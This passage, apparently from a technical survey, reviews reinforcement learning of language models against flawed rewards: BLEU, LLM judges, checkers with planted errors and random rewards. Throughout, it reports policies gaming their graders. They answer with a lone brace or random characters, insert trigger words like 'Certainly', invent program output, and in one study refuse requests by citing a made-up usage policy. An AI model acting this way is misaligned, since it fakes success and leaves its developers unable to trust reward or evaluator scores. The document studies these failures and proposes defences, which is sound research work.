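The policy trained with the copy penalty has the lowest error rate because it writes so little. ASC lowered the error rate and increased the number of supported authored sentences in all 20 combinations of model and question set, with median changes of −38% and +46%. Evaluators not used in training measured these changes. In a human check of Llama-3.1-8B's answers, the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%.

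Two LLM judges rated whole answers about equal before and after ASC training, even though the sentences were better supported afterward. Close paraphrases of a passage also pass the copy test, although the models wrote fewer of them after training in 17 of the 20 combinations. Because ASC gives no credit for declining to answer, the trained models refused less often, even when the passages didn't contain an answer.

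### When a weak metric is good enough

BLEU worked under favourable conditions. The policy couldn't see the references, its rollouts on the chosen prompts probably differed in more than wording, and most references were short enough for it to match. BLEU's formula limits the credit for repetition and penalizes answers that are too short. Training was also brief, with 5,000 prompts and 40,000 rollouts. The repetition that Wang and colleagues observed appeared only late in training, so BLEU might have shown similar problems in a longer run.

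A developer can check some of these conditions before training by sampling several rollouts per question from the untrained policy, having people mark them, and calculating the difference in average reward between correct and wrong answers to the same question. If the difference is near zero or negative, the metric is unsuitable, however closely its scores match human marks across a whole dataset. The developer should calculate the difference separately for each subject, because BLEU's results on writing are weak evidence of how it will perform on mathematics.

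This check covers only what the policy already writes. For any reward, Pham and colleagues suggest asking how much a policy could earn without showing the behaviour the reward is meant to teach. For a similarity reward, that means scoring answers that copy the prompt, repeat one good point, list every possible point, state only the obvious or decline to answer. If any of these scores higher than an honest attempt, the developer should change the reward before training, since penalising one shortcut may only lead the policy to another.

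The baseline should be plain fine-tuning on the same references for the same number of update steps, since it doesn't need a metric.

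## Training against LLM judges and flawed checkers

Answer checkers and LLM judges measure correctness more directly than word overlap does, but a policy can still find wrong answers that they accept. GRPO reinforces an accepted answer most strongly when acceptance is rare. If a judge accepts one rollout out of eight, that rollout's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, but if it accepts half the group, each accepted rollout's advantage is 1. A wrong verdict on a hard question can therefore change the policy more than a right verdict on an easy one. Probes are useful to the extent that they predict which wrong answers the policy will find during training.

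### What a clean probe leaves open

Suppose a developer scores 300 wrong answers from the untrained policy, and the judge rejects all of them. If the judge's false positive rate on such answers is x, the chance of this result is (1 − x)³⁰⁰. Setting it to 5% gives

$$(1-x)^{300} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.01$$

A judge that accepts 1% of these wrong answers would therefore still pass the probe about one time in twenty. A training run of 500 steps, with 128 questions per step and 8 rollouts per question, produces 512,000 answers. If half of them are wrong, a judge with a 1% error rate would accept about 2,560 wrong answers. The developer would need about 30,000 probe answers to rule out a rate above 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence. Even those would cover only the kinds of answer the policy writes before training changes it.

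### More accurate judges, worse training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, compared fixed tests with training runs in mathematics. They first tested three rule-based answer checkers, which rarely accepted a wrong answer but rejected between 5% and 22% of a strong reasoning model's correct answers, depending on the checker and the dataset. A typical error was rejecting 45° when the reference answer was π/4.

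To recover these answers, the researchers passed everything that the rules rejected to a small LLM judge, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. This judge recognised 49% of the correct answers among the rejects, and 68% of its acceptances were right. The researchers then fine-tuned a copy on about 20,000 of the model's own judgments that agreed with GPT-4o's. The copy recognised 62% of the correct answers, and 73% of its acceptances were right.

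They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on three datasets. The table gives the average score on six mathematics benchmarks for the first two datasets, and the score on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, for the third. General-Verifier is the specialised judge tested earlier with empty answers.

| Reward | DeepscaleR (mathematics) | Skywork-OR1 (mathematics) | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
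|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained policy) | 41.0 | 41.0 | 36.4 |
| Rules only | 55.0 | 58.7 | 41.4 |
| Rules and the original small judge | 57.3 | – | – |
| Rules and the fine-tuned small judge | 55.6 | 55.5 | 35.9 |
| Rules and General-Verifier | 57.0 | 60.6 | 45.0 |

Recovering missed answers helped, but it increased training time by 25.7% with the original judge. The fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the fixed test but produced a worse policy than the original judge did and, on two of the datasets, a worse policy than the rules alone. The mathematics scores come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they understate how badly some runs ended.

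GPT-4o, the held-out evaluator, compared answers to 1,000 training questions with the references at each checkpoint. Its verdicts had agreed closely with those of two human annotators. In the DeepscaleR run with the fine-tuned judge, the training reward and GPT-4o's score moved together until about step 450. The training reward then jumped, and GPT-4o's score fell steeply towards the end of the run. The scores diverged at about step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and step 200 on WebInstruct-Verified.

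The policy had learned to answer with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with a long string of random characters. In one case the reference was 0.3, and the judge's reasoning filled in that number from the reference, treated the lone brace as the set {0.3}, and concluded that it equaled 0.3. Each step used 1,024 questions with 8 rollouts per question, so the policy wrote about 3.7 million answers before the scores separated.

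### How well the probes predicted the runs

After seeing these failures, Huang and colleagues built 13 kinds of meaningless or manipulative answer and tried each on 471 questions. The table compares three of the judges they also used in training. The rules rejected some correct answers, and "Missed answers recovered" is the share of those that the judge accepted.

| Judge | Missed answers recovered | Single symbols accepted | Random characters accepted | Average over 13 kinds | Gaming in training |
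|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original small judge | 49% | 23.6% | 20.8% | 12.3% | None seen |
| Fine-tuned small judge | 62% | 29.5% | 10.6% | 18.8% | From about step 450 |
| xVerify-3B | 78% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.4% | None seen |

The probes correctly singled out xVerify-3B, a discriminative judge that gives a verdict without writing any reasoning. At the reported checkpoints over 550 steps, its reward stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's score, and the policy's accuracy on the AIME 2024 competition problems rose from 6.9% to 21.7%. The researchers suggest that written reasoning gives an answer more chances to mislead a judge. They may be right, but xVerify also differs from the small judges in size and training data.

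The probes were much less useful for distinguishing the two small judges. Fine-tuning halved the acceptance of random characters, yet these became one of the policy's two exploits against the fine-tuned judge. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to exploit the original judge, but both runs started from the same policy, so weakness alone can't explain why only the fine-tuned judge was exploited. With one run for each judge, the difference could be due to chance. It could also be due to the prompt, because the fine-tuned judge saw the question and the original judge did not, at least in the fixed accuracy tests. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, showing a judge the question greatly increased its acceptance of empty answers.

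A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers only roughly predicts training results. Gupta and Joshi report that, in Yan and colleagues' training runs, judges with 81% accuracy or less left a policy worse than it started, while those with 92% or more improved it. But although xVerify classifies answers far more accurately than math-verify, training with it raised the policy's score by only 0.8 points more in its developers' own comparison.

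### Errors planted in a checker

A real judge has many weaknesses at once, which makes it hard to tell which kind of error harms training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced one error at a time into an otherwise exact checker. The task was arithmetic such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using 64 new questions per step and 4 rollouts per question. A program could compute every correct answer, so they knew the true accuracy throughout.

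The table shows how often the trained models answered 500 new questions correctly.

| Error planted in the checker | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| No error | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common LaTeX marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
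| Accepts wrong answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The researchers say random errors delay learning but lower final performance only a little. That description fits Qwen better than OLMo, which was still 13.5 points short after 500 steps when the checker rejected half its correct answers. Both kinds of random error give J = 0.5, yet accepting wrong answers hurt Qwen more, while rejecting correct ones hurt OLMo more. J alone evidently doesn't determine how much a model improves in a fixed number of steps.

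The models learned to avoid systematic false negatives. When the checker rejected correct answers that used the LaTeX marker, the models stopped using it. In an extreme version, the checker rejected every answer that a language detector classified as English. Qwen switched to Chinese, while OLMo stayed in English and added repetitive words that made the detector misclassify its answers. Accuracy then rose for both models, but later than usual.

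Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate reached almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every rollout then received the same reward, so the policy had nothing more to learn from. Rewarding the word "Certainly" had a similar effect. The models added it to reasoning that was mostly sound, and soon received the full reward whether or not their answers were correct.

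"Python" was worse because it led the models to write code they couldn't run and then make up the output. One answer to the question above was −33.054, although the true value is 79.637. In shorter runs, OLMo3-32B showed the same broad pattern of delays, plateaus and collapse.

A low error rate at the start did not guarantee a better result. A checker that accepted near misses only above the true value, or only below it, accepted fewer wrong answers than the two-sided version, but training went worse, especially for OLMo, probably because the reward pushed every estimate in the same direction. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model, collapsed with every tolerance the researchers tried except the smallest, 0.0001, with which it stopped improving. The checker that accepted off-by-one answers in Xin's audit also used a tolerance of 0.0001.

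### How common the trigger is and what comes with it

The contrast between "Certainly" and "python" led Egashira and colleagues to ask whether answers with a trigger are better or worse than the policy's other answers. They call this the trigger's conditional advantage:

$$C = \frac{A_1 + A_2 + \dots + A_m}{m}$$

Here m is the number of sampled answers that contain the trigger, and $A_1$ to $A_m$ are the advantages those answers would get from an error-free checker. In the rope example, the four advantages were +1, −1, +1 and −1. A phrase that appears only in the first two answers has a conditional advantage of 0, and one that appears only in the two correct answers has a conditional advantage of +1.

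The researchers sampled 10,240 answers from untrained OLMo and picked out three-token phrases that occurred in 5% to 15% of them. They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 phrases, with a checker that accepted any answer containing the phrase. Four of the runs show the pattern:

| Phrase that the checker accepts | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | True accuracy after training |
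|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The last two phrases had almost the same conditional advantage, but one was twice as common. The policy trained with that phrase learned to repeat the prompt, which contains it, without ever answering. With the other phrase, "let me verify", the policy learned to solve the problems and the phrase disappeared. Phrases that tended to appear with correct answers spread even when they were fairly rare, because training on correct answers also made them more common. The reward then stopped distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy levelled off.

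The evidence comes from only one run per phrase on one simple task, and every phrase occurred in at least 5% of the answers. It is therefore little evidence about triggers that a policy writes once in ten thousand answers. But a developer who already knows of a weakness can estimate both quantities before training, by counting how often the untrained policy writes the trigger and checking how often those answers are right.

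The effect of a trigger also depends on how reliably the checker accepts it. When the checker accepted answers containing "python" every time, both models collapsed. At 80%, training was much slower but did not fully collapse, and Qwen began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, the models hardly exploited the trigger. A likely reason is that training favors the trigger only while it succeeds more often than honest answers. Both models could exceed 80% accuracy with an error-free checker, so even a trigger accepted 80% of the time could eventually become the worse choice.

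### When a clean run proves little

Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained normally with the checker that accepted "python", because it never wrote the word. Anyone who tested the checker only on this model would have thought it was safe. The fine-tuned judge in Huang and colleagues' DeepscaleR run would also have looked sound if they had stopped at step 400.

A training run is evidence that a reward is robust only if the policy had a real chance to exploit the reward's flaws. At a minimum, the policy must change substantially, train for at least as long as the planned run, and be able to write the kinds of answers that the reward scores wrongly. If the reward barely changes, the run shows only that the policy didn't learn to raise it.

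The time a policy needs to exploit a judge also varies widely. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges that graded answers against a list of criteria. Policies exploited six of the biases, after 68 to 478 steps, and never exploited the other two. In another experiment they cite, ten runs against the same judge on MATH differed only in their random seed, and five collapsed, so a developer who tried only one seed would have had an even chance of seeing no problem.

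### What the training record can't reveal

One might hope to catch gaming from the training data alone. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove that this is impossible in general. They count reward hacking as a rise in the reward together with a fall in correctness, which is stricter than counting every rise without improvement. If p is the share of answers that the reward accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q), provided the reward never rejects a correct answer. Correctness falls while the reward rises when

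$$p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$$

where a dot marks the rate of change during training. Suppose acceptance rises from 50% to 70%. If the wrong share of accepted answers grows from 10% to 40%, correctness drops from 45% to 42%. If it grows only to 30%, correctness rises to 49%, even though wrong answers now make up three times as large a share of the accepted ones.

Moya and colleagues also derive when the wrong share grows. Let G, H and N stand for correct answers, accepted wrong answers and rejected answers. For each group, let $\bar s$ be the direction in which the model's parameters must move to make that group more likely. The share q grows if and only if

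$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)\cdot(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\|\bar s_H - \bar s_G\|^2 > 0$$

The first term is positive when a change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours accepted wrong answers over correct ones. This could happen with "Certainly" if the word first spreads along with sound reasoning. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so wrong answers gain more influence as they become more common. This feedback may help explain why the reward in Huang and colleagues' run diverged so abruptly from the evaluator. But a negative first term can outweigh the second, so growth isn't inevitable.

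The impossibility result comes from comparing two cases with the same questions, policy and judge. Every answer the judge accepts is correct in the first case, but some are wrong in the second. Because the updates depend only on the judge's verdicts, training proceeds identically in both cases and leaves the same record of answers, rewards, probabilities and gradients. No program that reads only this record can tell the cases apart. No correction based on it, including penalties that keep the policy close to its starting point, can guarantee fewer accepted errors without also reducing correct answers.

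The proof treats any labelling of the accepted answers as possible. In practice, a person who sees a judge accept a lone brace knows the answer is wrong, but that knowledge isn't in the record. Moya and colleagues show that checking some of the accepted answers can supply it. They used such checks to correct the training of a language model whose reward was rising while its correctness fell, and this reversed the trend.

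### A policy that also fooled the evaluator

A held-out evaluator supplies outside knowledge only if the policy doesn't fool it too. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the trusted evaluator of answers to general instructions. They also trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores. Some of these judges gave a score directly, and others reasoned first. The Qwen3 judges didn't see reference answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about reference-based rewards.

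After fine-tuning, judges that scored directly and judges that reasoned first agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally well on a fixed test, but training against them produced very different policies. With direct-scoring judges, the reward kept rising while gpt-oss-120b's scores began to fall, the usual sign of gaming. Policies trained against reasoning judges received very high scores from gpt-oss-120b as well, including on new prompts.

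When the researchers read the answers, they found that the second group of policies was gaming both judges. Llama-3.1-8B had learned to refuse the request, cite an invented usage policy that forbade it, and then call the refusal appropriate. GPT-4.1, the default judge on the benchmark Arena-Hard-V2, also scored these answers highly. In creative writing, the small model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time and ranked above much stronger models. The judges' prompt already included a rule and formatting safeguards against answers written to win high scores.

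The reasoning judges had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores, and the researchers found that learning from the reasoning was essential to the judges' success. This training may also have passed on gpt-oss-120b's blind spots. But shared training can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4.1 had no part in it. An evaluator from another developer therefore offers only partial protection, and people still need to read the answers.

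A trusted reference should make this kind of gaming harder, because an invented refusal doesn't match it, but gaming is still possible. Huang and colleagues gave their fine-tuned judge the reference for every question, and their policy still learned to exploit the judge.

### What to record during training

Several of these failures would not have shown up in a graph of the training reward, or would have looked like success. The following records would have revealed them, or at least given a reason to look more closely.

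| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The held-out evaluator's score on the same questions at every checkpoint | A reward that rises without better answers |
| A person's verdicts on a random sample of accepted answers | Errors that the judge and the evaluator share |
| A person's verdicts on a random sample of rejected answers | Correct answers that the reward misses |
| Answer length, common openings and the share of near-identical answers | Collapse onto an empty or fixed response |
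| The share of groups in which every rollout earns the same reward | A reward that no longer separates answers |
| The frequency of each known trigger | A known weakness that is spreading |
| Results from the best and the last checkpoint, for several seeds | A late decline, or a result that depends on luck |

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the policy's own answers at the start and end of training, because rates from a fixed test soon go out of date. They advise against treating entropy, a measure of how varied the policy's word choices are, as a sign that training is going well.

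Human checks can be small if the developer repeats them. If 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain at least one of them 99% of the time. If 1% are wrong, the chance falls to 63%. Each sample should come from the latest answers, because a check at step 400 would have missed a failure that began at step 450.

### Hardening a judge on known failures

Once a run has exposed a weakness in the judge, the developer can fine-tune the judge to reject the answers that exploited it, then repeat the run. Gupta and Joshi describe the best test of this remedy, by Li, Wu and Liu. Over ten seeds, fine-tuning the judge on known failures cut the average number of false positives per GRPO run from 655 to 42. The median fell less, from 168 to 40, so much of the improvement in the average came from a few very bad runs. Across two datasets, the fine-tuning prevented all eight collapses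 that false positives had caused.

In a new round of testing, the researchers found further strings that the hardened judges accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. The experiment covered only one pairing of policy and judge, but it is stronger evidence than the results for Master-RM, which come only from fixed tests.

Fine-tuning a judge for general accuracy does not reliably harden it against manipulation. It made Huang and colleagues' small judge more accurate on ordinary answers, but raised its acceptance of manipulative answers that open with a claim to be correct from 21.7% to 35.0%. For the judge behind Master-RM, by contrast, training on ordinary verdicts alone had removed most of the false positives on empty answers. The effect apparently depends on the judge and the examples, so a developer should repeat the full set of probes after any fine-tuning. Some known failures should also be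 kept out of the training data to test whether the judge can reject failures it wasn't trained on.

After hardening, restarting from a checkpoint that predates the gaming is probably safer. Egashira and colleagues found that frequent triggers did more damage than rare ones, and a policy that has already learned an exploit will often produce it, and perhaps close variants too.

Where a trusted checker exists but is impractical to run at every step, the developer can alternate it with the flawed one. Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact checker on every tenth step was mostly enough to keep learning from plateauing, though it was still delayed. Preventing the "python" collapse required the exact checker on every second step. In most cases the policies kept writing the trigger but learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The flawed checker then accepted every answer, which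 gave the policy nothing to learn from, so nearly all the learning came from the steps with the exact checker.

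## Training with random and wrong rewards: the measured gains

Egashira and colleagues planted errors in a checker that otherwise worked. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced the whole checker with a coin flip, and their model's score on a standard mathematics benchmark still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 when they trained it on the correct answers. Many other teams had tested new rewards mainly on the same model, so their gains may also have had little to do with the reward.

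### Five rewards on one model

Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model already specialised in mathematics, with GRPO for 300 steps, using 64 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 problems from the MATH benchmark, where it scored 49.4% before this training.

| Reward | A rollout earns 1 if | Score after 150 steps | Score after 300 steps | Final gain |
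|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Its answer matches the true one | 78.2% | 78.5% | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Its answer matches the untrained model's most common answer in 64 tries | 76.4% | 76.5% | 27.1 |
| Wrong answer | Its answer matches a chosen wrong answer | 73.6% | 73.5% | 24.1 |
| Coin flip | A random draw comes up 1, with a 50% chance | 65.0% | 70.8% | 21.4 |
| Format only | It puts something in the box for the final answer | 71.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 |

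For the wrong-answer reward, the researchers kept only the training questions on which the majority vote was wrong, and rewarded answers that matched that vote. This run therefore differed from the others in both its questions and its reward.

The figures come from the June 2025 version of the paper. A critique by Chandak, Goel and Prabhu quotes another version, which gives 16.4 points for the format reward and 28.8 for correct answers. The training step measured matters more than the version. The format reward was 6.4 points ahead of the coin flip at step 150 and 7.6 points behind it at step 300.

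Shao and colleagues also tried random rewards with probabilities of 70%, 30% and 0.1%. All of them eventually raised the score by 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds. At 0.1%, a step with 1,024 rollouts produces about one reward on average. Usually only one question then affects the update, and its rewarded rollout gets an advantage of √15, or about 3.9. With a probability of zero, every advantage is zero, and the model didn't change.

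### Random rewards and wrong rewards

A coin-flip reward has a J of zero whatever the odds. Shao and colleagues suspect that it works because the way GRPO clips large changes favours whatever the model already tends to write. They point out that under GRPO the gains can't come from rewarding mostly correct answers. If most rewarded answers are correct, most unrewarded ones are too, and GRPO makes the unrewarded answers less likely.

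The wrong-answer reward is negatively correlated with correctness. It never accepts a correct answer, so its false negative rate is 1. If 40% of the wrong rollouts match the chosen answer, its false positive rate is 0.4 and J is 1 − 1 − 0.4 = −0.4. A negative J should lower accuracy, as it did in Gupta and Joshi's Python runs, but here the score rose by 24.1 points.

This may be because J treats all wrong answers alike. Suppose four of eight rollouts give the popular wrong answer after one slip in an otherwise sound solution, one is correct, and three ramble without reaching an answer. The first four get an advantage of +1 and the other four get −1. The update discourages the one correct solution, but it also discourages the three useless ones and encourages four that are mostly sound.

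Shao and colleagues offer two hypotheses for why rewarding wrong answers can still improve a model. The first is that many of the wrong answers are close to the true ones, so matching them takes largely correct reasoning. The second is that a rollout has to state a readable answer to match anything, so the reward works partly as a format reward.

A harsher reward would remove most of this partial credit. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) uses one that gives 1 to every wrong answer and 0 to every correct one, so J is −1. A rambling answer then presumably gets the same reward as a near miss.

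Even the format reward partly separated correct answers from wrong ones for this model. Before training, 78.9% of its answers on MATH-500 had a readable final answer, and 49.4% were correct. If all the correct answers were readable, so were about 58% of the wrong ones, which gives the format reward a J of about 0.42. The value may differ on the training questions. Still, a reward that ignores the content of the answer can favour correct answers when many failures are unfinished or badly formatted.

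### Other model families and newer questions

Shao and colleagues repeated the comparison on eight more models. Outside the Qwen family, spurious rewards mostly left scores flat or lowered them. The two OLMo 2 models' scores stayed fairly flat with spurious rewards and rose substantially only with correct answers. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained from correct answers and the majority vote. On the general-purpose Qwen2.5 models, the researchers report clear improvements from every reward except the random one, so even the reward for wrong answers helped.

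Two published training methods also improved Qwen models consistently but usually failed to help other models. One trains on majority-vote answers to the test questions, and the other trains on a single solved example. Nearly all rewards, including those for correct answers, barely improved models that had already been through reinforcement learning, such as Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct.

The gains also depended on the date of the test questions. On the AIME competition problems from 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with correct answers, 10.3 with the format reward and 10.2 with either the wrong-answer or the random reward. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the model's training data, correct answers had a clear advantage, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

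Each AIME set has only 30 problems, so 10.2 points is about three problems and 4.5 points is between one and two. The researchers averaged eight attempts per problem, but warn that differences below about two points may not be meaningful. They suspect the 2025 problems resemble Qwen's earlier training data less than the older problems do. Contamination, where the model has already seen the older problems, would produce a similar pattern.

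### Answers written as Python programs

Before training, 65.0% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers on MATH-500 contained Python code, although the model had no means of running it. When asked for the distance between (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program, wrote the output 10.816653826391969 itself, and correctly answered 3√13. With the format, majority-vote and wrong-answer rewards, the share of answers with code rose to about 90% within 15 steps. With random rewards, it rose more slowly and reached 95.6%. With rewards based on correct answers, it also rose sharply at first, but declined as the model got better at solving problems in words.

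Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time and answers without it 28.0%. (The paper also prints 35.0% for the second figure, but that doesn't fit the overall score of 49.4%.) If the share with code rose to 95.6% and nothing else changed, the score would be

$$0.956 \times 60.9\% + 0.044 \times 28.0\% \approx 59.5\%$$

This is a gain of about 10 points, less than half the gain from random rewards. Shao and colleagues instead split the gain by question. Averaged over the rewards, 58.3% of it came from questions where the model switched from words to code. Other causes may have contributed to the improvement on those questions, so this figure is probably best read as an upper estimate of the switch's effect.

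To test whether code was a cause, the researchers made models begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python."

| Model | Answers with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code | Normal score | Score with the Python opener |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% | 49.4% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 53.6% | 52.6% | 17.2% | 36.2% | 60.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% | 41.6% | 22.2% |
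| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% | 21.4% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% | – | – | 36.8% | 15.2% |

The opener helped the two mathematics models, whose answers were usually correct when they used code, and hurt the other three. In training, by contrast, 93.9% of Qwen2.5-7B's gain came from questions on which it switched from code to words.

Rewarding any answer that contained "python" also raised the mathematics models' scores but did little for the others. Egashira and colleagues' models collapsed under the same reward. The program output that models invent seems much more reliable in Qwen2.5-Math on MATH-500 than it was in their models on long decimals.

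Code explains only part of the gains. When Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from any answer containing "python", the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. But rewarding wrong answers still produced the full gain on MATH-500 and a smaller gain on harder tests, and rewarding correct answers also continued to work. A reward that only penalised text repeated more than ten times also raised the mathematics models' scores, because these models tend to repeat themselves.

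### Whether the starting score was too low

Chandak and colleagues examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and objected to the scores they reported for models before training. In most of the papers, these scores were well below those in Qwen's official releases or in standardised evaluations. In several, the score reported after training was lower than the untrained model's score when properly evaluated.

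Chandak and colleagues list ordinary causes of low scores before training, such as a poor prompt, unsuitable sampling settings, a low limit on answer length and a program that fails to read the final answer. Training that fixes these problems raises the score without improving the model's reasoning. Some of the official figures come from prompts with solved examples, and Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing these with scores from prompts without examples isn't entirely fair, but they argue that a method meant to improve reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt, which requires no training.

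Shao and colleagues' own experiments support much of this. They scored the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 with five prompts. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that an unreadable answer counts as wrong.

| Prompt | Score | Answers with a readable result | Accuracy on readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| Only the label "Math Problem" | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
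| From a standardised evaluation | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| From SimpleRL-Zoo, a training project | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| Meaningless filler text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

The filler was "lorem ipsum", the mock-Latin placeholder text. It raised the score by 19.4 points without any training, almost as much as 300 steps of training with random rewards. The increase in readable answers explains only a small part of this gain, because their share rose by just 5.2 points.

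After training with random rewards, the model scored 70.8% with the default prompt, 2 points above the untrained model with filler text. On 500 questions, the standard error of a score near 70% is about 2 points, so the two are hard to tell apart. The model trained on format alone scored 63.2%, the same as the untrained model with the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt. The model trained on correct answers scored 78.5%, well above the untrained model with any of the prompts.

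Shao and colleagues say that random text doesn't always help, so the filler text was a lucky choice and not an entirely fair baseline. The critics' argument doesn't depend on it, though, since two ordinary prompts also added 12 to 14 points. Training with the default prompt, the "Math Problem" label or the SimpleRL-Zoo prompt led to similar final scores, so a large part of the gain depends on how low the model's score is before training.

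In a follow-up post, the Spurious Rewards team acknowledge that different papers may report different baselines because of such sensitivity to prompts, but they stand by their result. The February 2026 revision of the paper keeps the gains of 21.4 and 29.1 points but adds that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements". This brings the team close to their critics, who also think the gain largely reflects what the untrained model could already do. The two sides differ mainly on whether to call the starting score a mistake.

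### Random rewards in open-ended writing

In mathematics, a developer can compare a random reward with a nearly ideal one from an answer checker. In *From Verifiable Dot to Reward Chain*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the random control on general instructions, which have no such checker. They gave each rollout a random reward between 0 and 1.

The researchers' own method extracts keywords from a reference answer and measures how many of them the rollout contains in the same order. It also runs small programs that check style, such as length and layout. They trained base versions of Qwen2.5 on 10,000 prompts and averaged the scores on five instruction-following benchmarks. They also tested the same models on MATH, although none of the training prompts was chosen to teach mathematics.

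| Training | Instructions, 3B | Instructions, 7B | MATH, 3B | MATH, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6 | 11.6 | 54.0 | 69.4 |
| Random reward | 11.0 | 12.6 | 59.7 | 68.3 |
| BLEU | 23.8 | 31.6 | 59.9 | 68.0 |
| Mean probability of the reference | 27.5 | 36.7 | 58.7 | 67.1 |
| Keywords and style | 31.1 | 39.8 | 60.6 | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuning on the references | 26.7 | 36.3 | 59.6 | 67.5 |

On instruction-following tasks, random rewards added at most 1.4 points, while the reference-based rewards added at least 14. Chang and colleagues also found no comparable gain from random rewards when they tested BLEU. The reference evidently supplies information that these models needed for the task.

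On MATH, by contrast, random rewards raised the smaller model's score by 5.7 points, and the full method raised it by 6.6. The other methods' gains were in between or slightly lower. Jiang and colleagues take their method's results outside writing as evidence that it generalises well. But their random-reward control shows that nearly any training on these prompts, even with a meaningless reward, would have given the smaller model a similar gain on MATH. Random rewards lowered the larger model's MATH score by 1.1 points.

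Another of their experiments removed only part of the information, by replacing the carefully chosen keywords with random words from the reference, excluding common words such as "the". The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 27.0 on instructions, compared with 31.1 for the full method and 18.1 for the style checks alone. Random words from the right reference thus accounted for 8.9 of the 13 points that the keyword reward added, so most of the gain came from having a relevant reference, and less from choosing the keywords well.

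### Random extras for software agents

Software agents search a code repository, edit files and run tests to fix a reported bug. The usual reward is 1 if the final code passes the tests and 0 otherwise, so GRPO gets no training signal when all attempts fail. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards*, added a small extra reward that ranks the failed attempts. The policy sees the reference fix and judges which of two of its own attempts made more progress. The extra reward stays between -0.15 and 0.15, so a failed attempt never scores higher than a successful one.

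The control used extras drawn at random from the same range. The trained model was Qwen3-14B, which was tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs.

| Reward | Bugs fixed per attempt | Bugs fixed in at least one of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 31.0% | 45.0% |
| Tests and random extras | 30.9% | 42.8% |
| Tests and ranked extras | 33.2% | 46.6% |

The random extra rewards didn't help, and the agent fixed fewer bugs over three attempts. The tests still supplied a working reward in all three runs, so this control is narrower than training on purely random rewards. It rules out the idea that any variation among failed attempts would have produced the gain. The gain is modest. The repeated evaluations used the same trained model, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

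### What a random-reward run measures

The final version of *Spurious Rewards*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, recommends runs with random rewards as controls for new training methods, along with tests on several model families. A control run shows how much of a gain appears without any information from the reward. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the gain from random rewards is 74% of the gain from the real one. For Jiang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter model, it is 86% on MATH but 7% on instructions. A developer therefore needs the control for each model, prompt and benchmark on which a claim depends.

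Training raised the score by 29.1 points with correct answers and 21.4 with random rewards, but the 7.7-point difference isn't necessarily what the model learned from the correct answers. Random rewards steadily increased its use of code, while correct answers eventually moved it back towards reasoning in words. The model trained with correct answers may therefore have learned more than 7.7 points' worth of mathematics and relied less on habits it had before training.

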